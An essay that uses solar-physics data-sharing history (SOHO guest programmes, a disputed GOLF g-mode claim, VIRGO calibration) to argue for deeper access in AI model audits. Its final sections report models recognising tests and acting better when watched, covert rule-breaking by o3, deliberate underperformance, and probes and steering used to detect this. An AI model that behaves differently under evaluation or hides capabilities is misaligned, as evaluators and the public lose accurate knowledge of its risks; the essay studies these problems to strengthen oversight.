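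NASA (2009) argued in an earlier version of its heliophysics policy that openness improves the data. Some users will assume that all the data are valid, but others will be suspicious, and their complaints are among the best sources of improvement. NASA said that many teams that worked openly had found this to be true. It named none of them and was defending its own policy, but the argument is plausible because a scientist whose reputation depends on a result has a strong motive to check the data behind it.

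Teams can also release rough data with a warning. In ESA's *PI resources*, a list of links to the instrument teams' own pages, the near-real-time data from Solar Orbiter's magnetometer carry the note "not for publication". ESA also publishes a small, quickly transmitted part of the data from all four instruments that measure the spacecraft's surroundings. In 1979 the Ulysses scientists similarly let one another look at data that they were not free to publish, whereas anyone can look at these Solar Orbiter data. The warning works only if readers choose to respect it, but a bad paper based on labelled data mostly harms its author's reputation.

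Small teams have a further reason to want protection, because a university group may be so busy running and calibrating its instrument that a larger group doing only analysis finishes the interesting papers first. The magnetometer team, for example, spent months in 2020 preparing data that it had hardly begun to study. NASA has a similar concern for students, who can lose years of work if somebody else publishes the same result.

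But exclusivity doesn't always favour small research groups. Solar Orbiter's instrument teams have dozens of members, often in many countries, while a lone researcher at a university that didn't help build the instruments has to wait. If the aim is to protect students and junior scientists, a team could reserve a few narrowly defined projects for them and release everything else. The SOHO PIs already required projects to have closely defined aims, so that approval for one topic would not cover a whole field.

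Exclusive periods also cause longer delays when a study needs several instruments. By 2009 NASA considered that heliophysics had moved beyond single experiments run by one PI's team, because its main questions required data from many instruments and missions. If five teams each have exclusive rights, anyone who wants to combine their data has to negotiate five agreements or wait until the last exclusive period ends. This problem was one reason the SOHO PIs wanted a joint policy.

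SOHO was planned to last two years, so an outsider who waited a year for calibrated public data would have had little time left to propose new observations based on it. A year's delay would also make the data useless for forecasting how solar storms will affect satellites and astronauts, which is why NASA now cites forecasting as a reason for prompt release.

Defenders of the SOHO terms could point out that the PIs welcomed outside scientists from the beginning of the mission, as long as they worked with the instrument teams, and that some could join formally as guest investigators. This suited scientists who wanted to add to a team's work, but it was much less useful to those who suspected that the team had made a mistake, because the PI could decide whether to cooperate. An AI evaluator who needs a developer's permission to publish has the same problem. Once the data are public, a sceptic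 can check them without anyone's permission.

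## How outsiders are let in before the data are public

A scientist who needs data before the public release must get access from the instrument team, or from an agency that can overrule the team. NASA and ESA have arranged such access in several ways, most of which separate the right to see data from the right to publish results based on them. A scientist with only the right to see the data can use them to plan an observation, or tell the principal investigator about an odd reading, but needs the right to publish before making it public.

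### Looking without publishing

The Ulysses rules that Wenzel reproduces required the PI's permission to publish and stated that studies relying mainly on another team's shared data should generally be collaborations with that team. The permission requirement had no end date, although the MOU gave PIs only a year of first publication rights.

SOHO's policy separated access for planning from access for analysis and research. The principal investigators' right to browse one another's data counted as planning access. ESA thought planning access could also help prospective guests check that the data they needed existed. To analyse data for publication, an outsider needed an agreement with the team, a place in a joint observing campaign or admission as a guest investigator.

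A ban on publishing is easy to enforce because the PI will probably read any paper that breaks it. It is much harder to tell whether a colleague with permission to browse the data has secretly analyzed them. The SOHO teams could accept that risk because the worst likely result was that someone else got the credit. An AI developer that shows an evaluator its model's weights faces a greater risk, because a copy of the weights can be used to do harm even if nothing is published.

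In practice, permission to publish could also depend on whether a team had finished its own first papers. By August 1996, the teams for two of SOHO's ultraviolet spectrometers, SUMER and CDS, had submitted theirs. Outsiders were then free to publish from these instruments' data within the general policy, according to the SOHO Science Working Team's *Minutes of the 20th SOHO SWT Meeting* (1996). The working team, which included the PIs, noted that the situation was apparently different for the other instruments.

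### How SOHO admitted guests

A guest investigator is an outside scientist who wins a place through a selection process and works with a mission's data under agreed rights. ESA planned the following procedure for SOHO in 1995:

1. ESA and NASA issue a joint call for proposals every year. Applicants first send a letter of intent, then a full proposal.
2. The project scientists' office forwards each proposal to the PI team that the applicant wants to work with. The PI comments in writing and may object.
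3. A committee named by ESA and NASA rates and ranks the proposals and writes a referee report on each.
4. Successful applicants look for money. NASA considers the American proposals for funding, and everyone else applies to national or international agencies.
5. The PI team gives each guest a contact person, who works with the guest until the project ends.
6. Guests who need archived data get access to the approved data only. Those who have agreed to help with new observations can lose their rights if they don't turn up.
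7. On the six instruments that ESA classed as coronal, the guest has priority for 12 months, either for the data or for the research described in the proposal.
8. Within a month of finishing, the guest submits a report with the main results and copies of any papers.

The guest's priority applied within the host team too. This mattered because a guest's proposal explained a promising idea to the people best able to pursue it themselves. After the 12 months, the team would decide what to do next in consultation with the guest. Guests could also use data from SOHO's other instruments for their approved topic, on the same terms as co-investigators.

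### What a PI could object to

PIs could object to a proposal if it duplicated their declared major objectives, demanded too much of the team's resources, or interfered with other PI programmes for technical reasons. The last two grounds are practical, since a small team has limited hours and a telescope can point at only one target at a time. The objection to duplication protects the team's scientific interests.

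At the PIs' meeting in July 1993, somebody asked what would happen if a PI refused a guest "simply because he wanted to take over his clever ideas", and who would have the final word. The SOHO Science Working Team's *Minutes of the 10th SOHO SWT Meeting* (1993) record no answer. Under the 1995 plan, the PI's comments went to the selection committee, so the committee appears to have had the final word. But the PIs would help choose the committee that judged their objections, because ESA and NASA were to name its members after hearing recommendations from the working team as well as from their own advisory groups.

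The duplication rule also depended on when a team declared its objectives. Fleck (1998) reports in *Guest Investigator Programme* that the working team thought it would be impossible to provide the objectives in writing before the call for proposals. A team that can list its objectives after reading the proposals can make almost any of them count as a duplicate.

The PIs also argued about how much access to give guests. An early draft would have made 30 percent of observing time or data available to them. According to Fleck, the working team found this potentially relevant for the coronal instruments but "meaningless, or even harmful" for the others. By June 1994 the figure remained only as a possible cut-off for the committee. The 1995 plan turned what seems to have been a share for guests into a cap. The committee would accept proposals for the coronal instruments in order of rank until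 they filled 30 percent of the observing time. For the other instruments, each team would set a maximum number of guests in advance, although the working team had earlier seen no need for one.

### Guests who had to join the team

A guest on a coronal instrument could be given a single solar eruption to study, or one kind of analysis to do on data that the whole team was using. Dividing the work this way was harder for SOHO's three helioseismology instruments, which use oscillations at the Sun's surface to study its interior and need long, unbroken series of measurements. ESA considered the three particle experiments' data equally hard to divide among investigators.

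Guests on these six instruments therefore had to become members of the PI's team, possibly for a limited time. They had to follow the team's rules on dividing the work, reporting and authorship, and might have to attend its scientific meetings. In return, they had the same rights as other members and would generally be lead authors of papers on the direct results of their proposed research.

Even on the coronal instruments, guests worked within a team. The SOHO Science Working Team's *Minutes of the 12th SOHO SWT Meeting* (1994) stress that SOHO was a principal investigator (PI) mission, not an observatory, and that guests would take part in the teams "rather than simply use the data". On an observatory such as Hubble, astronomers compete for time to carry out their own projects.

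Being a member of the team helps a guest check a result. The guest can learn the instrument's quirks, see how the team processes its data and ask the person who wrote the software why a reading looks strange. But the guest also reports to the people whose work is in question and needs their agreement to extend the project. That makes it harder to announce an independent conclusion, though the guest can still reach one. Being lead author helps only if the team's rules allow the paper to be published.

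Approval depended on whether the proposed research added to the team's existing expertise. This test also favoured people who would help the team over people who would check its work, because repeating an analysis with the team's own methods would add no expertise, however useful the result.

PIs could also bring people in themselves. In 1993 they agreed that each PI would appoint his own team, and that informal, "private" guests would have the same rights as co-investigators. An outsider whom the PI liked could skip the committee, so the formal programme mattered most to outsiders without a PI's support.

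### What happened when the calls went out

The first call drew about 100 letters of intent. The *Minutes of the 22nd SOHO SWT Meeting* (SOHO Science Working Team, 1997) record 82 proposals, of which the committee recommended 69 as scientifically sound. *Community involvement in SOHO* (Fleck, 1998) gives an earlier count of 86 proposals. On either count, most proposals passed the scientific review, but the successful applicants still needed funding.

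The PIs had worried about money from the start. Alan Title, a Lockheed scientist on one of the American-led instruments, said in 1993 that a guest programme without funding would make no sense. Others feared that the committee might prefer Europeans for financial reasons. But only four of the 53 proposals in the second round came from outside the United States, according to the SOHO Science Working Team's *Minutes of the 24th SOHO SWT Meeting* (1997), even though European scientists led most of the instruments.

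Funding probably explains much of this. According to SpaceNews' *SOHO Guest Investigator Programme* (2001), the guest programme was the only way to get money for SOHO-related research in the United States, while Europeans got no money from it and had to apply elsewhere. Some Europeans may also have joined teams informally. Eleven of the 53 proposals concerned the solar interior, so the obligation to join a team did not deter everyone.

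The first guests got existing data at most a few months before the public. SOHO's normal operations began in April 1996, so its oldest routine data were due to become public around April 1997. The committee did not meet until 20 November 1996, and successful applicants then had to arrange their funding. The funding, the chance to request new observations and the team's help were probably worth more than the head start.

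Restricting access also took work. The archive staff had to keep tables of who held rights to which data, and the principal investigators were to check them on a web page. When the working team asked in January 1997 how the team running GOLF, a helioseismology instrument, planned to supply data, the GOLF team was still waiting for a document on how the archive would control access.

The SOHO guest investigator programme was in its fifth round by January 2002. ESA's *SOHO Guest Investigator Programme Announcement of Opportunity* (2002) allowed projects of up to three years and strongly encouraged applicants to contact the PI teams early, mainly to find out whether their observations were feasible. ESA's science director would choose among the non-American proposals, and a NASA official would choose among the American ones. Guests still got a contact person and had to submit a final report.

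The 2002 call omits the 30 percent limit and the 12 months of priority, perhaps because so much of SOHO's data was in accessible archives by then. Earlier, a PI could object that a proposal was incompatible with the team's declared objectives. The 2002 call made compatibility with those objectives one of the criteria for judging every proposal.

Ulysses got its guest programme late, after reviewers who approved an extension beyond October 1995 recommended giving people outside the existing teams a chance to take part. According to ESA's *Ulysses Guest Investigator Programme*, nine guests joined the mission's science working team in April 1997. One of them, Tim Horbury, had already worked with the Ulysses magnetometer team and wanted to add data from another instrument. He later became the principal investigator of Solar Orbiter's magnetometer, which suggests that guest programmes can also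 help train future insiders. None of the nine project summaries includes a plan to check a result that an instrument team had published.

### Solar Orbiter's interdisciplinary scientists

ESA planned to give instrument teams even more say over guest investigators on Solar Orbiter than they had on SOHO. The teams would set the selection criteria in consultation with the mission's science working team. Guests would agree on their tasks with the principal investigators, and ESA's project scientist would also have to agree.

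ESA also created a more independent position, the interdisciplinary scientist. These scientists work on a theme that spans several instruments, and ESA wanted them to provide "top-level oversight of mission science". They apply through an open call, and independent peer reviewers judge their proposals on scientific quality and value. They have the same data rights as members of the instrument teams, without having to join a team. Their research must not require extra resources or a redesign of the instruments.

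The principal investigators (PIs) still have some influence over the interdisciplinary scientists. The teams must share data with these scientists, but under procedures to be agreed in the working team, whose executive members are the PIs and the project scientist. Before the data are released, the interdisciplinary scientists can presumably use them only for calibration and verification, like the teams.

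Independent review can work for ordinary guests as well. PROBA2 is a small ESA satellite that observes the Sun. According to PROBA2 (2016), at least five referees assessed each guest proposal, and at least four of them came from outside the satellite's two instrument teams. The mission's science working team then chose eight. Since 2024, PROBA2 has issued a joint call for guests with the team running Solar Orbiter's extreme-ultraviolet imager.

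### A guest who thinks the PI is wrong

Suppose a SOHO team reports that gas is rising through part of the corona at 10 kilometres per second, and a scientist elsewhere suspects a calibration error. She wants to analyse the same data before their public release and to publish her conclusion.

Under the Ulysses rules, an outside scientist who doubted a PI's result would have needed that PI's permission. She would have had a better chance under SOHO's programme, because the committee could accept her proposal over the PI's objection. The 12 months of priority would then protect her work from the team.

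But she would have to reveal her suspicion at the start, since the PI would read her proposal. A conscientious PI might find the error and correct the paper, which would be good for science but leave her with little credit. A defensive PI could correctly object that checking the team's main result would duplicate one of its major objectives. The PI could also say that explaining the calibration to her would take too much of the team's time. An AI developer allowed to object on the same grounds could turn away an evaluator because its own staff had already tested for the danger in question.

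Under ESA's 1995 plan, which made no exception for guests who disagreed with the team hosting them, a critic admitted by the committee would still have a contact person from that team. She would have access only to the approved data, so if she found she also needed calibration images, she would have to ask for them. The team's publication policy could also include a procedure for approving or vetting papers.

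An outside scientist who doubted a result from a particle or helioseismology instrument would have to join the instrument's team to get the data early, and a proposal that openly promised to refute the principal investigator would be unlikely to get her accepted. She would do better to offer a new method and test whether the result held up. ESA's own example of welcome expertise was a statistically better way to analyse a helioseismology instrument's measurements.

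An interdisciplinary scientist on Solar Orbiter could make her case about a disputed measurement to independent reviewers and compare the measurement with data from other instruments. She would still need the instrument team's knowledge of the calibration, but the principal investigator has to supply calibration data and software along with the instrument's manual.

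## Open archives and what outsiders have found in them

Public data let a sceptic check a result only if the archive holds the right files. With only the team's finished measurements, she can repeat the analysis but has to trust the team's calibration. She may spend years learning how the instrument behaves before she can check anything if the archive holds only raw readings.

### What a stranger needs

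In its 1995 plan for SOHO, ESA sorted the data into three levels:

- **Level 0:** the raw data, as the PIs receive them.
- **Level 1:** data in physical units, corrected for effects that the team knows in advance, such as uneven sensitivity across a camera's detector or the spacecraft's changing distance from the Sun.
- **Level 2:** data also corrected for the instrument's long-term degradation and for changes in its calibration.

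The step from level 1 to level 2 is the hardest to check. Nobody knows at launch how fast a detector will age, so the team has to estimate this later and may revise the estimate. *Calibrating 15 years of GOLF data* (Davies and García, 2011) describes continuing work on corrections for ageing and temperature in GOLF, one of SOHO's helioseismology instruments. ESA expected PIs to replace archived data whenever they had a better version, so careful researchers have to record which version they used.

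To check a level 2 result from the beginning, an outsider needs the lower-level data, the software and tables that convert them, and a record of what the instrument and spacecraft were doing at the time. The outsider also has to be able to understand the files without help from the team. ESA adopted a labelling standard for SOHO that let anyone look up a description of the data, "possibly years later".

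ESA's 2007 plan for Solar Orbiter required the teams to deliver raw data, calibrated data and the calibration software. SOHO's teams delivered a more varied collection. According to NASA's *SOHO Mission Archiving Plan* (2008), the archive held uncalibrated spectra from SUMER and CDS, and the files and software for calibrating them. GOLF's team had three calibration methods and treated calibration as unfinished research, so it supplied three versions of its level 2 data. MDI, an instrument run from Stanford University, mapped motions and magnetic fields on the Sun's surface. Its team wrote that the best information on its calibration was in journals, conference proceedings and doctoral theses. An outsider could find all this, but it would take time and effort.

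### The archives in 2026

SOHO's archive has been growing for three decades. ESA's *SOHO's 30 years in numbers* (2025) lists 60 terabytes of archived data, 24 million images, 7,000 papers and 300 doctoral theses. NASA's *SOHO's Pioneering 25 years in Orbit* reports that scientists had published almost 6,000 papers by the mission's 25th anniversary, so they have added roughly 200 a year since. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *SOHO marks 30 years of solar observation* (2025) reports that most of the instruments still work.

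According to NASA, by 2008 the public could get the least processed data within minutes or hours after they reached the ground, and more processed data within a few months to a year. There were copies of the archive on both sides of the Atlantic. Most of MDI's data, more than 150 terabytes, were in a separate archive at Stanford.

ESA's *Documentation* page for Solar Orbiter has sections for instrument documents, calibration files with monthly reports, the spacecraft's orbit and notes on each archive release. The site also offers tutorials, charts of what the archive contains and an interface that lets programs search it. A newcomer can therefore start from one menu instead of searching through theses.

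ESA doesn't appear to publish user numbers for either archive, or a total number of papers for Solar Orbiter. The SOHO total shows that the data are useful, but not how much outsiders have done with them, because it includes papers by the instrument teams. Individual cases are more informative about outsiders' work.

### A claim about the Sun's core

The Sun vibrates constantly. Its pressure modes, or p modes, are sound waves, and scientists have used them to measure how the interior rotates, down to about a fifth of the Sun's radius from the centre. To measure the core's rotation, they would like to use gravity modes, or g modes, in which buoyancy pushes displaced gas back into place. These are strong in the core but fade in the churning outer layers, and they probably move the surface by only about a millimetre per second.

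Scientists have been reporting g modes since 1976 without independent confirmation. When ESA and NASA selected SOHO, many thought g modes would eventually be found. The most detailed claim came from Fossat, Boumier and colleagues (2017), in *Asymptotic g modes*. The 14 authors knew SOHO's GOLF instrument well, and one, Alan Gabriel, had been its principal investigator.

Instead of looking for g modes at the surface, they looked for their effect on sound waves passing through the core:

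1. They took 16.5 years of GOLF's measurements of the velocity of the Sun's surface and cut them into eight-hour pieces, with a new piece starting every four hours. Allowing for gaps, this gave them 34,612 pieces.
2. For each piece, they calculated how strongly the Sun was vibrating at each frequency. The p modes appear as a row of peaks about 67.5 microhertz apart. One divided by this spacing is the time a sound wave takes to travel through the Sun's centre to the other side and back.
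3. They measured this travel time for every piece by fitting a parabola to a peak in a second spectrum. The average was 4 hours, 6 minutes and 47 seconds, and the individual values varied by about 52 seconds either way.
4. They looked for regular rhythms in the travel times. A g mode that slightly changes the core should make the travel time rise and fall with the mode's own period, here between 9 and 48 hours.
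5. No single g mode stood out, so they looked for a pattern that many modes would share. The Sun's rotation splits each mode into several frequencies with a nearly constant gap between them. The team slid the spectrum of travel times along itself and measured how well it matched at each shift, a technique called autocorrelation.

The best match, at a shift of 210 nanohertz (nHz), was 4.7 standard deviations above the average. Fossat and colleagues put the probability of such a peak arising by chance at less than one in a thousand. They also ran the analysis on ten artificial data sets without g modes, and none produced a peak above 4 standard deviations.

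The size of the gap depends on how fast the core rotates. For the two simplest families of g modes, the team used these formulas:

- first family: gap = Ωg/2 − Ωp
- second family: gap = 5Ωg/6 − Ωp, and twice that value

Here Ωp is the average rotation rate that affects the p modes, about 433.5 nHz, and Ωg is the unknown average rate that affects the g modes. Autocorrelation can't distinguish a positive gap from a negative one, so if the first family produced the 210 nHz peak, Ωg could be about 447 nHz, meaning that the core rotates much like the rest of the Sun, or almost 1,290 nHz. The slower rate should produce a peak near 60 nHz from the second family, but the team found none. The faster rate should produce peaks near 630 and 1,260 nHz, and the team found both. The best overall fit was 1,277 nHz, which implied that the core turns once a week, 3.8 times as fast as the layers around it.

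### How the signal disappeared

Within a year, a group in Göttingen tested the claim by downloading the GOLF data and writing their own version of the analysis (Schunker, Schou and colleagues, 2018, *Fragile detection of solar g modes by Fossat et al*). They found the same main peak, at 4.0 standard deviations. But they at first misunderstood what the original paper meant by "6-bin smoothing" of the spectrum, and got a much weaker signal until two of its authors explained the term. They also had to decide how complete each eight-hour piece of data had to be, because the paper didn't specify this.

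They then changed the analysis one choice at a time. Two more re-analyses followed in 2019: Appourchaux and Corbard (2019), in *Searching for g modes*, and Scherrer and Gough (2019), in *A Critical Evaluation of Recent Claims Concerning Solar Rotation*. These are some of the changes that weakened or removed the signal:

| Choice | Original analysis | Changed to | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
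| Start of the data | 11 April 1996 | Two hours later | No significant peaks | Schunker and colleagues |
| Time between measurements of the travel time | 4 hours | 3.9 hours | Signal gone | Schunker and colleagues |
| Method of locating the peak in step 3 | Fitted parabola | Centre of mass of the peak | Main signal much weaker | Schunker and colleagues |
| Averaging of GOLF's readings | 80 seconds | 60 seconds | No detection | Appourchaux and Corbard |
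| GOLF's two light detectors | Average of both | Either one alone | No detection | Appourchaux and Corbard |
| Instrument | GOLF | GONG and BiSON, two networks of telescopes on the ground | No detection | Appourchaux and Corbard |

The change of start time is the most damaging. Removing two hours from 16.5 years of data discards almost nothing, but it moves the boundaries of all the eight-hour pieces. A vibration inside the Sun shouldn't depend on where an analyst puts those boundaries. When Schunker and colleagues removed four hours, so that the boundaries fell in the same places as before, the signal returned.

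They also tried measuring the travel time every five hours. The largest peak was then at 498 nHz, which would mean a different and even faster rotation. Other peaks were close to where the formulas predicted. If Fossat's team had happened to choose five hours, it could have announced a different result with some of the same supporting evidence.

Fossat's team had reasons for some of its original choices. The parabola gave the least noisy travel times, as Schunker and colleagues confirmed. Smoothing the spectrum made physical sense because the gaps between the frequencies are nearly, but not exactly, constant. But the amount of smoothing the team chose was also the one that made the peaks most significant, and picking settings this way makes it easier to mistake noise for a signal.

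Appourchaux and Corbard had an unusual advantage because Corbard had co-authored the 2017 claim. Using the claim's original settings and newly calibrated data, they found the 210 nHz peak again. But when they extended the series to 22 years, which should have made a real signal clearer, this peak fell below their threshold, while the one at 630 nHz passed it. They recommended a much stricter threshold for a discovery of this importance.

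In a follow-up paper, Fossat and a colleague matched hundreds of predicted g-mode frequencies to the spectrum of travel times. Appourchaux and Corbard also tried this kind of matching on more than 2,000 simulated spectra of pure noise, and the results could look just as convincing. The real data even matched predictions based on values that are impossible for the Sun. With hundreds of peaks and at least five adjustable numbers, an analyst can nearly always find a good fit.

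Scherrer and Gough also objected on physical grounds. The claim attributed the main peak to a family of g modes whose effects on a sound wave should cancel between opposite sides of the Sun, so the method should not have detected them. The follow-up paper also implied surface movements of very roughly 50 centimetres per second, far above the limit from earlier searches. When Scherrer and Gough applied the method to data from five other instruments, including two on SOHO, they got similar-looking graphs with the main peaks in different places. They suspected a regular disturbance on the spacecraft because the signal depended on timing relative to the clock on Earth, but they found no spacecraft operation that matched it.

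Open data let several groups test a surprising claim quickly, and a detailed reading of the paper alone would not have revealed that a two-hour shift removed the signal. But these critics already knew the field well. Philip Scherrer was the principal investigator of MDI, and the new GOLF calibration came from Appourchaux and others at or close to the institutes that built the instrument. Schunker and colleagues used the calibrated data as they were and tested only how Fossat's team had analyzed them.

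Fossat's team made its data public, answered questions and sent Scherrer and Gough the version with 80-second averages. The case therefore shows that outsiders can find an honest mistake when the people who may have made it cooperate. An AI developer that wanted to conceal a dangerous result would have good reason to withhold the version of the data in which it appears.

### Where the question stands now

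Scientists have not yet confirmed a detection of solar g modes. *Amplitudes of Solar Gravity Modes* (Belkacem, Pinçon and Buldgen, 2022), a review of the theory, estimates that the most promising ones are weaker than GOLF's detection limit by a factor of only about two. Given the uncertainties, the modes could be just out of reach. *Solar Neutrino Flux Fluctuations Caused by Solar Gravity Modes* (Hatta, 2026) says that firm detection with the usual optical methods may take a few more decades of observations.

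Leclerc, Le Saux and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of inverting the rotation of the solar core*, predict six vibrations that combine a g mode in the interior with a wave nearer the surface. These should be easier to detect than pure g modes and would still carry information about the core. Measuring the core's rotation would help decide between two theories of how magnetic fields redistribute the Sun's rotation. One predicts that the core turns at the same rate as the layers around it, and the other predicts that it turns about three times as fast. So a rapidly rotating core is still possible, even though the 2017 evidence for it has not held up.

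### Comets that nobody planned to find

SOHO's LASCO instrument, like Solar Orbiter's Metis, is a coronagraph. It blocks the Sun's bright disc, so it also shows comets that pass very close to the Sun and would otherwise be lost in the glare. SOHO has discovered more comets than any other observatory, according to *30 years of SOHO staring at the sun* (2025). The 5,000th discovery dates from 25 March 2024, according to DIYPhotography's *30 Years of SOHO*. Zhukov (2025) gave a total of 5,176 at a meeting for the mission's anniversary.

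Volunteers, many with no scientific training, spotted most of the comets by going through the free online images frame by frame, according to Space Daily's *A satellite sent up in 1995 to watch the sun* (2026). Finding comets was not one of the mission's aims, and the LASCO team could hardly have employed enough people to search every image for them.

This is the best argument for opening the archive to everyone rather than to a few selected applicants. A selection committee has to judge a proposal by what the applicant expects to find, and it would probably have turned down an amateur with no training and no particular comet in mind. But comet hunting is unusually easy for newcomers. A comet appears as a speck that moves from one image to the next, so the volunteers could find one without knowing how the camera had aged, and anyone else could confirm it by looking at the same images. A small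 error in a calibrated measurement is harder for newcomers to find and for others to confirm.

### Is the Sun getting brighter?

Ageing matters much more to scientists who want to know whether the Sun's total energy output is slowly changing, which also matters for the Earth's climate. SOHO's VIRGO instrument measures this output, the total solar irradiance, with two kinds of radiometer, PMO6V and DIARAD. Years of sunlight change a radiometer's sensitivity, and scientists can't tell from the raw readings how much of a drift comes from the Sun and how much from the instrument.

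Suppose a radiometer's readings fall by 0.30 percent over ten years. A team that attributes the whole fall to the instrument's ageing will report a constant Sun, while a team that attributes 0.25 percent to ageing will report that the Sun has dimmed by 0.05 percent. Both teams have used the same readings and made no arithmetic errors.

The PI's institute in Davos, Switzerland, and a group at Belgium's Royal Meteorological Institute corrected measurements from SOHO's VIRGO instrument for ageing in different ways and arrived at different long-term trends. In 2008 the SOHO archive offered both the VIRGO team's agreed series and the Belgian group's own level 2 data from DIARAD.

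The VIRGO team's section of the archiving plan, which NASA published that year, lists the Belgian data for the final archive. Beside the entry is a comment, apparently left in by mistake, that the data ("their product") "could be left out - I agree, they are wrong anyway". This may have been right about the science, but leaving the data out would have made it harder for later users to discover the disagreement. An instrument team that decides what goes into the archive can remove a rival's work without hiding any of its own.

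The same plan provided some protection by including the level 1 data from both radiometers, so a scientist who distrusts both corrections can start again from that data. She would still have to work out how each radiometer aged in space, and the people who know most about that belong to the two groups that disagree.

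## What a model's internals show that its answers do not

An evaluator with black-box access to an AI model sees only the finished product, the model's answers, and has nothing like VIRGO's level 1 data to go back to. The model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Solar physicists don't have this problem, because observing the Sun with SOHO doesn't change how it behaves.

### Models that recognise a test

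Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace. A simulated customer tried to buy weapons-grade uranium, and the model refused. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but a tool that translates the model's activations into text described the conversation as a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

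Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness." It does no harm if a model that refuses a request in a test would also refuse a real customer, but an evaluator can't determine this from the refusal alone.

In an early case in 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated, unprompted, during an information retrieval task that somebody was testing it, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model voiced them so often.

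A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports results from a joint project with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary user could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the reasoning before the model continues.

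*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model may therefore spot most tests and behave no differently in them. Evaluators have to check, for each model, whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Asking the model is of limited use because a deceptive one could lie.

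### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple formula that scores a model's activations for signs of one particular thing, such as a test. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how it works:

1. The evaluator writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
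2. She records the activations at one layer of the model. Suppose they average (3, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 2) for the real-user prompts.
3. She subtracts the second average from the first and gets (2, −1). This is the direction in which activations move when a prompt mentions a test.
4. The probe scores any activation *h* as *w·h + b*. Here *w* is (2, −1), and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. She sets *b* to −2.5, so that a point halfway between the two averages scores zero.
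5. A new conversation produces the activation (2.5, 1). Its score is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. The score is positive, so the activation looks more like those from the test prompts.

The probe only reads the activation, but steering changes it while the model is running, replacing *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction and *α* sets how far to push. If *v* is (2, −1) and *α* is −0.5, the activation (2.5, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5), and the probe's score falls from 1.5 to −1. The model's later layers then use the changed activation. If the model now helps the uranium buyer, its earlier refusal probably depended on signs that it was being tested.

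Heidari and colleagues tried both techniques on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They built probes for six models and gave the models both prompts from real users and questions from standard tests. For each model, the probe at the best layer scored a random test question as more test-like than a random user prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But an AI judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs, and the judge's scores hardly correlated with the probe's.

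This could mean that models often represent being in a test without mentioning it. But test questions also differ in style from real users' prompts, and a probe might be detecting that difference. Steering gives some evidence that the direction is related to tests. When the researchers steered four of the models towards the test side of the direction, the models wrote more about being in a test, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the judge's 0-to-3 scale.

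Fine-tuning can also expose a model that does a task badly on purpose. A few correct examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so a model that improves sharply after training on them probably already had the skill.

Reading a model's unpublished reasoning requires no mathematics and may be the most useful of these methods for now, though it works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and had an AI auditor look for them. The auditor's success with black-box tools, which included the reasoning text, correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the models mentioned the bias in their reasoning.

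### The argument for white-box audits

The argument that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Auditors can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying flaw. The model's explanations of its decisions often don't match how it reached them. When a request is refused, auditors can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused it.

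Casper and colleagues made a good case that deeper access allows more kinds of tests, but they did not measure whether auditors who have it find more problems. They also report that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, said there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

In May 2026, Apollo Research added evaluation awareness to the argument in a piece written with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that every model recognises black-box tests and that this materially affects the results. This assumption is a reasonable precaution, but it goes further than the evidence. Apollo also argues that outside evaluators should get the same access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

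### Anthropic's results from inside its own models

Much of the evidence that Apollo Research relies on comes from Anthropic. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined simulated conversations from an automated audit, after removing those that openly mentioned tests or monitoring. They found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, mostly in the activations rather than the text. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. As a control, they checked about 2,700 turns from real programming work at the company. Seven of these showed awareness in the activations, and none showed it in the text.

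They then tested whether the awareness mattered, using an earlier version of the model:

1. They made three steering directions from paired prompts. One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored situations, and the last contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't.
2. They weakened each of these signals throughout the model, about as strongly as they could without producing strange output.
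3. For comparison, they steered with directions that had nothing to do with tests, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.
4. They ran the automated audit again and compared the scores.

With the test-related signals weakened, the model behaved moderately worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception towards users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with this steering, the model behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. An audit without steering would have made the model look somewhat better than it was.

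The trains served the same purpose as the artificial data sets in the search for solar g modes. Fossat's team also passed that check, but its signal vanished when Schunker and colleagues moved the start of the data by two hours. To test Anthropic's result as thoroughly, an outsider would have to vary the layers, prompts and steering strength one at a time, which requires access to the model's activations.

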